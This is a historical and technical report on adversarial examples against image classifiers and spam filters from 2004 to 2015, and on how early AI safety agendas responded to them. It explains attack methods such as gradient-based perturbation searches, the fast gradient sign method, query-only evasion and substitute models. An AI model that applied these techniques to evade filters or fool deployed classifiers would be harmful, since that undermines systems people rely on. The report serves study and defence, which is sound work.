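# Adversarial examples, 2013 to 2016, and what the early AI safety agendas made of them

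## Background: image classifiers, the safety agendas and a fair test of foresight

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a learned model err. In the experiments of 2013 to 2016, it was usually an image that the model had classified correctly, changed so slightly that a person would see no difference. Researchers call this change the perturbation. The familiar illustration is a photograph of a panda, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses. A network labels the original "Panda" and gives the altered copy some other label.

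In the same years, a handful of researchers wrote the first technical agendas for AI safety, which listed problems to be solved before people could rely on advanced AI systems to behave as intended. The image experiments were relevant because they showed models with excellent test scores failing on pictures that any person would find easy. The question is how much these researchers took from the experiments, and how much more anyone could have expected of them on the evidence then available.

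### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and outputs one label from a fixed list. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers of the period used for small experiments, each picture has 784 pixels, so the input is 784 brightness values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A colour photograph needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) writes the classifier as a function f from ℝᵐ to {1, …, k}, where m is the number of pixel values and k is the number of labels.

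An image classifier uses an image's pixels to compute a score for each category, and the highest score decides the label. In a review of the field for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) print the scores that a network computed for a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog: 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian, and so on down to 0.4 for white wolf and Siberian husky.

These scores depend on adjustable numbers called weights, which are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. A typical deep network (one with many layers of simple computing units) had hundreds of millions of weights at the time. Training uses a loss function, which measures how far the scores are from the desired ones. The loss is low when the right label scores well above the others and high when a wrong label does. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how much the loss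 would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with another batch of labelled images until the average loss stops falling.

The loss depends on the pixels as well as the weights. An attacker who knows the weights can hold them fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would increase the error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the procedure that makes training practical, also computes this gradient efficiently, so the attacker needs no special tools.

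### Measuring a change to an image

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the measure. Write x for the original image, η for the list of changes to its pixels, and x + η for the altered image. A norm turns η into a single number, and two norms matter most here:

- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images: ‖η‖₂ = √(η₁² + η₂² + … + ηₙ²).
- The L-infinity norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any one pixel: ‖η‖∞ = max |ηᵢ|.

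If an image has four pixels with the values (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), adding (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) gives (0.23, 0.46, 0.70, 0.90). The L2 norm of that change is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its L-infinity norm is 0.04. Changing each of the four pixels by 0.025 instead, up or down, gives the same L2 norm but an L-infinity norm of 0.025. An attacker who may change no pixel by more than 0.03 can make only the second change.

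The two measures also behave differently as images grow. If every pixel changes by 0.025, the L-infinity norm is 0.025 for an image of any size, but the L2 norm grows with the number of pixels and reaches 0.7 for a 784-pixel digit. To keep figures comparable, Szegedy and colleagues divide the L2 norm by the square root of the number of pixels. This gives a typical change per pixel, which is 0.025 in this example.

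Goodfellow and colleagues defend the max norm by pointing to the limited precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, about 0.004. A classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than that, however many pixels they affect.

Neither norm measures what a person sees. As LeCun and colleagues observe, two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can differ greatly pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds can have very similar pixels. A norm is a reasonable stand-in for "the same picture" only when it is tiny, which is why much of the early work concerns tiny changes.

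### The usual test and the worst case

After training, researchers evaluate the model on a test set of labelled images that come from the same source as the training images but were not used in training. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training data. The test assumes that training and test inputs are drawn independently from one probability distribution, as *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) states. When this assumption holds, the error rate on the test set is a good estimate of the model's average-case performance, meaning how often it will err on further images from that source.

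Worst-case performance is a different quantity. With y for the correct label and ε for the largest permitted perturbation, the two are:

- average-case error: the share of images for which f(x) ≠ y;
- worst-case error: the share of images for which some η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + η) ≠ y.

The test error is a lower bound on the worst-case error, since η may be zero, but otherwise doesn't determine it. Suppose that a model misclassifies one millionth of the space immediately around each test image. Ten thousand random draws from that space would all miss the misclassified part about 99% of the time. An attacker with the gradient can use it to search for that part, and may find a misclassified input next to every test image. Two models with the same test error can therefore have different worst-case errors, one close to the test error and the other close to 100%.

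The gap is easy to produce even in a very simple model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which does little more than take a weighted sum of the pixels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits in which each pixel could change by up to 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. Changes that large are visible, but the comparison is still fair because MNIST digits are almost pure ink or blank paper and people read the altered ones without difficulty. Szegedy and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of networks with test errors below 2% to zero, with a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel.

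Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. One cause is distributional shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A network trained on carefully chosen photographs may do poorly on casual phone pictures, or on pictures from a different camera. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that is then shown a fish.

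Unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples call for different remedies. A developer who worries about a new camera can collect pictures from it, measure the average error on them and retrain the model. An adversary chooses each input to suit the model, and can choose again after the retraining. An unfamiliar input can also be plainly different, as a fish is from a cat, whereas an adversarial image looks just like the ordinary test image beside it. Formally, both can be treated as changes in the test distribution, and Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe the adversary as choosing an exceptionally difficult distribution at test time. But it is better to keep the two apart when reading the agendas, because an author could worry about unfamiliar surroundings without ever having heard of adversarial examples.

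### The safety agendas and their dates

In this report, a safety agenda is a document from 2014 to 2016 that lists technical problems to solve so that advanced AI systems behave as intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, released two of the four central agendas, one in December 2014 and another, on machine-learning systems, in July 2016. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* is dated 23 January 2015; Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted its first version. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, appeared in June 2016.

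Work on deceiving classifiers is older than any of them. In a lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow (2016) began his timeline with an attack on spam filters that Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004. Goodfellow (2018) notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues published their attack earlier in 2013 than Szegedy and colleagues, whose preprint came out at the end of the year. The table gives the date of first public release where a preprint preceded the conference version. Citations often give the later year, so relying on them would date some of the evidence too late.

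| Date | Adversarial examples | Safety agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues: attack on spam filters | |
| 2013 | Biggio and colleagues: attack on trained classifiers | |
| December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues: imperceptible changes to images | |
| December 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues: a fast attack; separately, the first "fooling images", meaningless to people but confidently labelled | MIRI's first technical agenda |
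| January 2015 | | *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* |
| November 2015 | Defensive distillation, a proposed defence | |
| February 2016 | An attack without access to the model's weights | |
| June 2016 | | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| July 2016 | Attacks that survive printing and photographing; an attack that defeats defensive distillation | MIRI's machine-learning agenda |
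| August 2016 | Stronger attacks for testing defences | |

### Judging without hindsight

Anyone who reads these agendas today knows what happened next and will find that knowledge hard to set aside. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. The classic evidence is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff.

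In his first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For some students, the passage included an extra sentence that reported one of the four outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was. Among English-speaking students, the average estimate for a British victory was 33.8% without a reported outcome and 57.2% when the passage reported that the British had won. A false report of a Gurkha victory also raised the estimate for that outcome, from 21.3% to 38.4%. Across six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

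The reports also changed which facts seemed relevant to the students. One sentence in the passage described British officers who learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated it far more relevant than students who had no report did. A reader of a 2015 agenda runs the same risk, since a passing remark about robustness can look like a missed opportunity to someone who knows that robustness turned out to be difficult.

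Trying to ignore the outcome helped little. In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without the report, and their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, which comes closest to the task of judging an old document, students who knew the outcome guessed what students who didn't know it had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

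Later evidence is more mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the study, in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, the average estimate was about 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight instructions. But participants who had first judged in hindsight lowered their estimates from 58.9% to 49.2% when asked for foresight, so people can sometimes make the correction that Fischhoff's students could not. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated the outcome as less foreseeable after learning it, while their memories of what they had expected shifted towards it.

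The size of the bias is uncertain, but even a small bias can distort a verdict based on an impression of what was obvious. It is safer to judge a document only by what was public, and visible to its authors, when it was written. By January 2015, Szegedy and colleagues' paper had been public for thirteen months and Goodfellow and colleagues' paper for about one. It is fair to ask why an agenda from that month made no more of the first paper, but much less fair to ask this about the second. The failure of defensive distillation in July 2016 cannot count against that agenda.

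Whether a safety agenda could have taken account of a result depends on whom its writers were in touch with, as well as on when the result was published. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* acknowledges comments from Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, and from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich. Its writers had ready access to people who followed the field, which makes it harder to argue that they could not have known about its preprints. This does not prove that anyone had pointed them to the relevant ones.

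### Five levels of uptake

The agendas differ in length and purpose, so the later sections compare them by placing each on a five-step scale. The scale was created for this report and does not appear in the agendas.

1. Absent. The document contains neither the results nor any worry close to them.
2. A similar worry without the evidence. The authors discuss, say, failure in unfamiliar conditions or deliberate manipulation, but do not mention adversarial examples.
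3. Cited as an illustration. The authors mention the results as an instance of a point they have already made on other grounds.
4. Used as a mechanism with a consequence for safety. The authors explain how such errors could arise in a more capable system and what harm would follow.
5. Made a research problem with proposed work. The authors set out something for researchers to do about it, such as an experiment to run or a guarantee to prove.

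An agenda's level is the highest that any passage in it reaches. The third and fourth levels are the hardest to tell apart. A workable test is whether the argument would stand unchanged without the citation; if it would, the citation is an illustration. The fifth level requires a task definite enough for a researcher to begin work on it, so a general call for more robust systems does not qualify.

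A low level is not in itself a fault. An agenda about the logic of self-modifying programs may have had little reason to discuss images that a classifier mislabels, and an agenda published in the same month as a key experiment could hardly have built on it.

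## 2004 to 2013: from evaded spam filters to fooled image classifiers

Spammers were altering messages to get past learned filters years before anyone altered a photograph to fool a neural network. Filters of the early 2000s relied largely on which words a message contained, so spammers added words typical of ordinary mail and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. Engineers rebuilt the filters by hand each time. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary.

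Their classifier was naive Bayes, the standard spam-filtering method at the time. It gives each word a score, which is positive if the word is more common in spam than in legitimate mail and negative if it is rarer. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer who knows the scores can get a message through with the fewest added words by choosing those with the most negative scores until the total falls below the threshold. In the experiment, each added word lowered the spammer's utility by one unit and a delivered message raised it by 20, so up to 20 additions were worthwhile. Of the 481 spam messages in the test collection, the filter missed 94 in their original form and all 481 after the spammer had added words.

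Dalvi and colleagues then worked out the filter's best reply. For each incoming message, the new filter considers which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probabilities as evidence that it is spam. It missed only 93 spam messages, but this recovery depends on the spammer behaving as the filter's designer expects. When both sides kept adapting, the new filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but the two sides never reached a stable pair of strategies. Words that spammers used heavily stopped being signs of legitimate mail, so the spammers dropped them, and a round later they were useful again. Dalvi and colleagues also explained that existing methods for data that drift over time would not help, because those methods allow the data to change, but not in response to the classifier.

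### Attacks with less knowledge and on more models

The spammer in that game knows everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped this assumption. Their spammer can only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive. The spammer starts with a legitimate message that gets through and makes it more like the intended spam. Each change removes one difference between the two messages, or replaces two differences with one, and the spammer keeps it if the filter still lets the message through. For filters that add up word scores, Lowd and Meek proved that the final message differs from the intended spam by at most twice as many words as the best possible disguise does.

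They tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With 23,000 English words to choose from, the median disguise needed 23 word changes to get past a naive Bayes filter and 10 to get past a maximum-entropy filter, which also adds up word scores. The median attack needed 261,000 test messages for the first filter and 119,000 for the second, falling to 25,000 and 10,000 when the spammer used only the 1,000 most common words. In 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the other filter, the search could not start because none of the words it could change at first altered the filter's decision. Still, the attack worked without access to the model's weights, eleven years before researchers did the same to image classifiers.

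A group at Berkeley gave the field a vocabulary. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), they sorted attacks on learning systems by three properties:

- Influence. A causative attack tampers with the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished model.
- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one particular input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack succeeds with any error of a broad kind.
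- Security violation. An integrity attack gets a harmful input accepted as harmless, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

In these terms, altering an image to fool a trained classifier is an exploratory integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as is standard in security. They suggested defences such as penalising complex models and adding randomness, but called this part of their work speculative. Four of the five authors developed the scheme further in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2010.

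The attack closest to the later work on images is in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017). The year is that of the preprint; the paper itself appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2013. Earlier evasion attacks covered only linear classifiers and a somewhat broader family with conveniently shaped boundaries. Biggio and colleagues needed only a score with a gradient. If g(x) is the score, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones, and x⁰ is the attacker's original input, the attack is:

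minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The attacker moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers g, pulls it back if it is further than d_max from the original, and repeats. The distance d represents the effort needed to make the changes. Biggio and colleagues aimed for a strongly negative score because an input that only just crosses the boundary fails if the defender adjusts the threshold slightly.

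They demonstrated the method on MNIST digits by altering a 3 until a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a weighted sum of the pixels, reliably classified it as a 7. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7. Their main experiment used malicious PDF files and classifiers that counted keywords in a file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. With the threshold set to block 0.5% of legitimate files, adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past the linear classifier.

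Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust in the same test, because their score was nearly flat around many malicious files. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped at once. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective, which pulled the file towards regions where legitimate files were common, the search evaded the networks too. The networks had appeared robust only because one search method failed, and several later defences would appear robust for similar reasons.

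Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who had no copy of the target classifier. This attacker collected 100 sample files, labelled them with the target's answers, trained a substitute classifier on them and attacked the substitute. For the attacks without the added term, the evasion rate was only slightly lower than with full knowledge of the target. In their conclusion, Biggio and colleagues suggested that a defender might add attack samples like these to the training set.

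### Why deep-learning researchers took little notice

By the end of 2013, researchers had published attacks that used gradients, queries alone or a substitute model, and had proposed training classifiers on attacks. Yet none of the thirteen references in Szegedy and colleagues' paper of that December is about security. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that work on deep networks had been rediscovering well-known phenomena, and that many papers wrongly date the field from 2014. In November 2014, a lecturer at Carnegie Mellon University wondered what adversarial examples would look like for other classifiers, in slides later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*. He remarked that someone should try a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had done the year before.

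Biggio and Roli document the neglect but do not explain it. The content of the security papers is probably a better explanation than obscurity. Security researchers presented the adversary as a peculiarity of spam, malware and fraud, where somebody gains from each error. A researcher who classified photographs of dogs had no such opponent. Most of the broken models were also simple, and it would have been easy to blame the failures on that. Obscurity can't be the whole reason, because the topic had appeared at two leading machine-learning conferences, in a 2006 ICML paper on worst-case deletion of features and a 2007 NIPS workshop.

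The earlier attacks also had a different aim. A spammer needs a message that still sells the product, and a malware author needs a file that still runs, but neither needs the altered version to look identical to the original. The successful attacks could change the input noticeably, so it is not very surprising that they worked. Szegedy and colleagues found errors on images that looked unchanged to a human.

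This matters for judging the safety agendas, because anyone looking for attacks on learning systems in 2014 could have found a decade of them, but not by following the references in the new paper on neural networks.

### The search for the smallest perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know what deep networks learn. A good network recognises an object from viewpoints that are far apart when measured pixel by pixel. Researchers had taken for granted that it would also give the right answer in the immediate neighbourhood of a training image, where nothing visible has changed. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by searching that neighbourhood for errors. For an image x and a wrong label t of their choice, the problem was:

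minimise ‖η‖₂ subject to f(x + η) = t and x + η ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The first condition requires the network to give the chosen label. The second keeps every pixel between black and white, so that the result is still an image. Solving this exactly is hard, partly because f returns a label, which stays constant and then jumps, so it gives a search no direction to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore used the loss instead, which changes smoothly with the pixels:

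minimise c‖η‖ + loss(x + η, t) subject to x + η ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss term pushes the image towards the label t, and the first term penalises the size of the change. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is very large, the search changes almost nothing and the label stays the same. If c is very small, the classifier assigns t with high confidence, but the perturbation is larger than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues tried a series of values for c and solved the problem for each with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses the gradient and an estimate of how the gradient is changing. They say they search for the minimum c, but with the formula as printed, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still produces the label t.

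This procedure would find the smallest possible perturbation if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, so smaller perturbations than the ones they found may exist.

They attacked three kinds of network:

- small classifiers for MNIST digits, some of them linear and others with hidden layers;
- AlexNet, a well-known network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs;
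- QuocNet, a network with about a billion weights trained without labels on some 10 million images from YouTube, to which they attached a classifier that separated cars from everything else.

Szegedy and colleagues report that they could make every network they tried misclassify every image they tried. AlexNet, for example, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". They chose the original photographs at random and did not discard any. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

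The same attack worked on linear classifiers, although the paper is about deep networks. Fooling one of them took an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as for networks with two hidden layers. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, raised the figure to 0.14, but the classifier then misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits. The weakness evidently did not require depth, a finding that Goodfellow and colleagues followed up on a year later.

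### Transfer to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether images made to fool one MNIST classifier also fooled the others. If they didn't, an attacker would need access to the particular network under attack. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier got wrong. The first row, taken from their separate list of training errors, gives each classifier's error rate on unaltered images. The numbers in a network's name are the sizes of its hidden layers, and the autoencoder is a classifier built on a layer first trained to reproduce its input.

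| Images | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Made for linear, weak decay | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Made for linear, medium decay | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Made for linear, strong decay | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
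| Made for 100-100 network | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| Made for 200-200 network | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Made for autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Random noise | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Stronger random noise | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Some of these error rates do not show transfer. The linear classifier with strong decay misclassified 21.1% of the images made for the 100-100 network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images. The two networks with hidden layers give a cleaner test because neither made any errors on the unaltered images. The 100-100 network misclassified 20.3% of the images made for the 200-200 network, and the 200-200 network misclassified 6.6% of those made for the 100-100 network. Larger random noise fooled neither network. The highest error rates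 on these two networks, 47% and 48%, came from images with more than twice the distortion.

Random noise had to be very strong to do comparable damage, so the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues showed digits with noise of standard deviation 1, as large as the whole brightness range. The digits were barely readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

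All the classifiers in the table had learned from the same images, so the shared errors might have come from quirks of that collection. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits in half. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other. Each network misclassified about 2% of ordinary test digits. The researchers then altered the test digits to fool one network and tested the others on them, first with the smallest perturbation that worked (about 0.06 on average) and then with the same perturbation enlarged to 0.1.

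| Made for | Shown to | Training data | Errors, smallest perturbation | Errors, enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | different halves | 8.2% | 50% |

Random noise of either size left the error rates between 2.2% and 2.8%. The smallest perturbations made for one network raised the error rate of another, trained on separate data, to only two to four times its ordinary level. The enlarged perturbations transferred much better, probably because the smallest ones stop just past the first network's boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further on. An attacker who wants transfer should therefore go well past the first boundary, much as Biggio and colleagues had advised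 for a different reason.

Szegedy and colleagues called the shared fraction "relatively large", which is fair for the enlarged perturbations but generous for the others. They measured transfer only on small digit classifiers, none of which used the convolutional design used for photographs. A reader in early 2014 had good evidence that adversarial examples could transfer, but none that they transferred between large photograph classifiers.

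### A bound on instability

Szegedy and colleagues next asked how far a network could amplify a small change. A deep network passes its input through a series of layers, φ₁ to φ_K. For each layer k they looked for a constant L_k, called a Lipschitz constant, such that for every input x and every change η:

‖φ_k(x + η) − φ_k(x)‖ ≤ L_k ‖η‖

If L_k is 3, layer k can at most triple the length of a change. The next layer can stretch the result again, so the constants multiply, and the whole network can lengthen a change by a factor of at most L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

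A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant b and replaces negative values with zero, giving max(0, Wx + b). Adding b does not change the distance between two outputs, and replacing negative values with zero never increases it. Only W can lengthen a change, by a factor of at most its operator norm, which equals its largest singular value. L_k is therefore no larger than the operator norm of W. Pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region, do not lengthen a change.

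The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Their product is about 790,000, excluding the normalisation layers, which have their own bound. So the calculation does not rule out an invisible change to the image that transforms the output.

The bound also doesn't show that any such change exists. To reach the product, a perturbation would have to line up with the most sensitive direction of every layer in turn, and there may be no image for which this happens. A small bound would be far more informative, because it would guarantee stability. If the winning label leads by a margin M in the final scores, no perturbation shorter than M/(√2·L) can change the label, where L is the bound. For AlexNet, L is 790,000, so with a margin of 10 the guarantee covers lengths only up to 0.000009. This is useless in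 practice, because changing one pixel by a single step out of 255 already has a length of 0.004.

Szegedy and colleagues stated that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, and that the analysis does not explain transfer. They proposed adding a penalty on the bounds during training, but did not try it. The Carnegie Mellon lecturer found the analysis unpersuasive as an explanation because a Lipschitz constant describes the worst case over all possible inputs, while the puzzle concerned inputs close to ordinary images. Szegedy and colleagues also suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, which would explain why ordinary tests miss them. They admitted that they did not know how often such examples occur. The dispute over causes began the following year.

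### Single units and random directions

The first half of the paper is about how researchers interpret a network. A common method was to take one unit in a late layer and collect the images that activated it most strongly. If they all showed, say, white flowers, the researcher concluded that the unit had learned to detect white flowers.

The usual method looks for images that strongly activate a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues instead drew a random vector v and looked for images with a large value of ⟨φ(x), v⟩, where φ(x) is the list of activations in a layer. This value is a randomly weighted sum of all the layer's activations. On both MNIST and AlexNet, the images for a random vector seemed to have as much in common as the images for a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations taken together, and that single units are no more meaningful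 than random combinations of units.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for adversarial examples, because the comparison rests on looking at rows of pictures. The Carnegie Mellon lecturer pointed out that people readily find themes in random lists of words, and asked how much meaning they would see in an equally large set of randomly chosen training images. Szegedy and colleagues did not include that control. Still, anyone who hoped to check a network by listing what its units detect had reason to hesitate. That method also uses only natural images, so it could not have revealed the errors on slightly altered versions of them.

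### A first attempt at training on the examples

Szegedy and colleagues also tried training networks on adversarial examples. They compared this to hard-negative mining, a computer vision technique in which developers find the training examples a model gets wrong and give them more weight in the next round. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones made against the current network, and mixed it into the ordinary training digits.

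The resulting network had two hidden layers of 100 units and a test error below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Szegedy and colleagues saw the gain only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on the results. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the image.

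These figures measure errors on ordinary digits. Szegedy and colleagues used the adversarial examples to improve average-case performance, and did not report how well the retrained network withstood a new attack. As the Carnegie Mellon lecturer noted in 2014, the training might only have moved the adversarial examples elsewhere.

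## December 2014 to 2015: a fast attack and the first adversarial training

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues needed many gradient calculations to find each altered image, and they did not establish what caused the errors. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues, Szegedy among them, argued that the cause was that the networks were too linear, and from this they derived an attack that needs only one gradient calculation per image. Early guesses had been that the errors came from the networks being highly nonlinear. Researchers at the time commonly thought of deep networks that way, according to a later survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

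### How tiny changes add up

Take a model that computes a score as a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score the most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative:

η = ε sign(w)

Every term of w·η is then positive or zero, and the score rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). This equals εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the rise in the score grows with the number of inputs.

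A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that each input may change by 0.007 and that the average weight has a size of 0.01. One input can then shift the score by 0.00007, which is negligible, but all the inputs together can shift it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In the Samoyed example from LeCun and colleagues' review, the score for Samoyed was 10.3 higher than the score for the next breed.

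Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each of the 150,528 inputs moves up or down by 0.007 at random, the typical shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03. An attacker who chooses the signs gets a shift √n times larger, here almost 400 times. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues needed such strong random noise to do any damage.

The weight of 0.01 is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the average weight does not shrink as the number of inputs grows. A deep network also does more than compute a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers deliberately keep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. The common unit that replaces negative values with zero is exactly linear for positive ones, and engineers tune units with an S-shaped response to stay mostly in the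 nearly straight middle. Other researchers soon questioned how much of the problem this near-linearity explains.

### The fast gradient sign method

To attack a network, Goodfellow and colleagues treated its loss as if it were linear near the image. Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with the correct label y, and ∇J for its gradient with respect to the pixels. For a small change η,

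J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇J

The last term is a weighted sum again, with the gradient in place of the weights. The change that raises it the most, when no pixel may move by more than ε, is therefore

η = ε sign(∇J)

This is the fast gradient sign method. If the gradient for three pixels is (0.3, −0.02, 0.001), the attacker changes them by +ε, −ε and +ε, and the loss rises by about 0.321ε. The third pixel contributes almost nothing to that rise, but the max norm limits each pixel's change separately, so the attacker changes every pixel by the full ε.

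The method does less than the 2013 search. It does not look for the smallest change that works, and in this form it does not aim at a particular wrong label. The attacker simply raises the loss on the correct one. It was still enough to fool most models on most images:

| Images | Model | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | linear classifier (softmax regression) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
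| MNIST | maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The rescaled CIFAR-10 pixels had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a change of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The panda example comes from the same paper. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the pattern of signs, shown alone, "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. After Goodfellow and colleagues added the pattern, scaled by ε = 0.007, to the photograph, GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's scale for pixel values, which is wider than 0 to 1, a change of 0.007 is about one brightness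 step out of 255.

The panda example doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that Alexey Kurakin and colleagues later measured error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for ε between 2 and 32 brightness steps. Allowing sixteen times as much change made little difference. This suggests that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to what happens further away, and that a single step often misses more damaging changes within the same limit.

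### Evidence for the linear explanation

If a network is nearly linear, its scores should follow nearly straight lines as an image moves in one direction. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten scores for a handwritten 4 as they increased ε, and found long straight segments. The wrong labels also persisted over a wide range of ε. So adversarial examples fill broad regions, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they might be scattered like the rational numbers. Broad regions also help to explain transfer, because a perturbation only needs to point roughly the same way as a second network's gradient to fool that network too.

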